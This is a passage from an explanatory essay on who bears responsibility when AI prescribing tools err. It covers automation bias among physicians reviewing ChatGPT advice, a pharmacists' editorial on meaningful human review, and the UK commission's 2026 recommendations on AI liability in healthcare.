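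Automation bias has also appeared with language models. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. The group that received advice without errors scored 84.9%, and the group that received deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, although all the physicians had been trained to use AI critically.

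The reviewers in these experiments caught some of the errors, so approval can still be useful. But the experiments weaken the argument that whoever signed should be held responsible for an error because a careful person would have noticed it. If most trained people miss a certain kind of error, missing it is poor evidence of carelessness, and a court that asks what a reasonable doctor would have done should take that into account.

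Goddard's method also suggests a better form of approval, in which the doctor estimates the dose from the child's true weight before seeing the order. The difference between 270 mg and 600 mg would then be obvious. This takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for children and high-risk medicines.

### Authority to match the responsibility

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* sets conditions for treating human review as a real check. "Human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from a quick click on an alert to an independent assessment by someone who may reject the recommendation. Effective review requires time, information, training, a clear way to escalate, and institutional support for staff who override the system. For high-risk decisions such as children's doses, the editorial calls for review by both a pharmacist and a prescriber.

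It also argues that a hospital can't make pharmacists responsible for an AI system without giving them authority over it. They would need a say in choosing the system, access to its performance data and incident reports, and the power to restrict or stop it. By that standard, the doctor in the invented case had too little authority to be mainly accountable, because he or she could reject one order but could not change the adult limit or turn off a triage agent that kept dropping units.

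In the editorial, hospital pharmacists argue for a framework they have not tested. Their proposal to record the system's original output separately from the action a professional finally authorised would still be useful in court. A judge could then see whether the doctor had changed the order, questioned it or accepted it within two seconds.

### The UK commission's recommendations

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advised the government on these questions, published its report on 10 September 2026, in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. Its earlier call for evidence received 761 responses. According to Mondaq, between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents considered the legal framework for liability insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. People who answer such a call are likely to care about the subject already,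 but the agreement between groups with opposing interests is notable.

The report makes 44 recommendations. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes several that bear on a chain of agents:

- Contracts between manufacturers and health care providers should clearly allocate responsibilities, including who delivers the necessary risk controls (recommendation 28).
- Organisations should have clear ways to report and share safety information throughout a product's life (recommendation 18).
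- Providers should train their staff to use AI in their work (recommendation 33).

Recommendation 28 would have been useful before the invented overdose, because a contract that made one named party responsible for preserving units would have removed the excuse that nobody had that job. But a contract between a manufacturer and a hospital does not include the doctor who signs the order, and the stronger party could use it to shift risk to the weaker one, as the terms for coding tools do. Training also has limits, as the physicians in Pakistan showed.

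techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the technology industry's response, says the commission also called for clear liability arrangements. Its members had told regulators that unclear liability creates "a climate of fear" for developers and deployers, so the industry shares the doctors' complaint about uncertainty, if not necessarily their preferred answer. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, takes the report as confirmation that health professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities.

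The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists stronger accountability among the medicines regulator's ten priorities for the next year, but notes that the government's response does not immediately change the law. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in England, was already preparing guidance on AI liability in June, as Arab 48 reported. Until the law changes, a British doctor who approves a wrong dose from an AI system could still face the kind of claim that the Medical Protection Society described.
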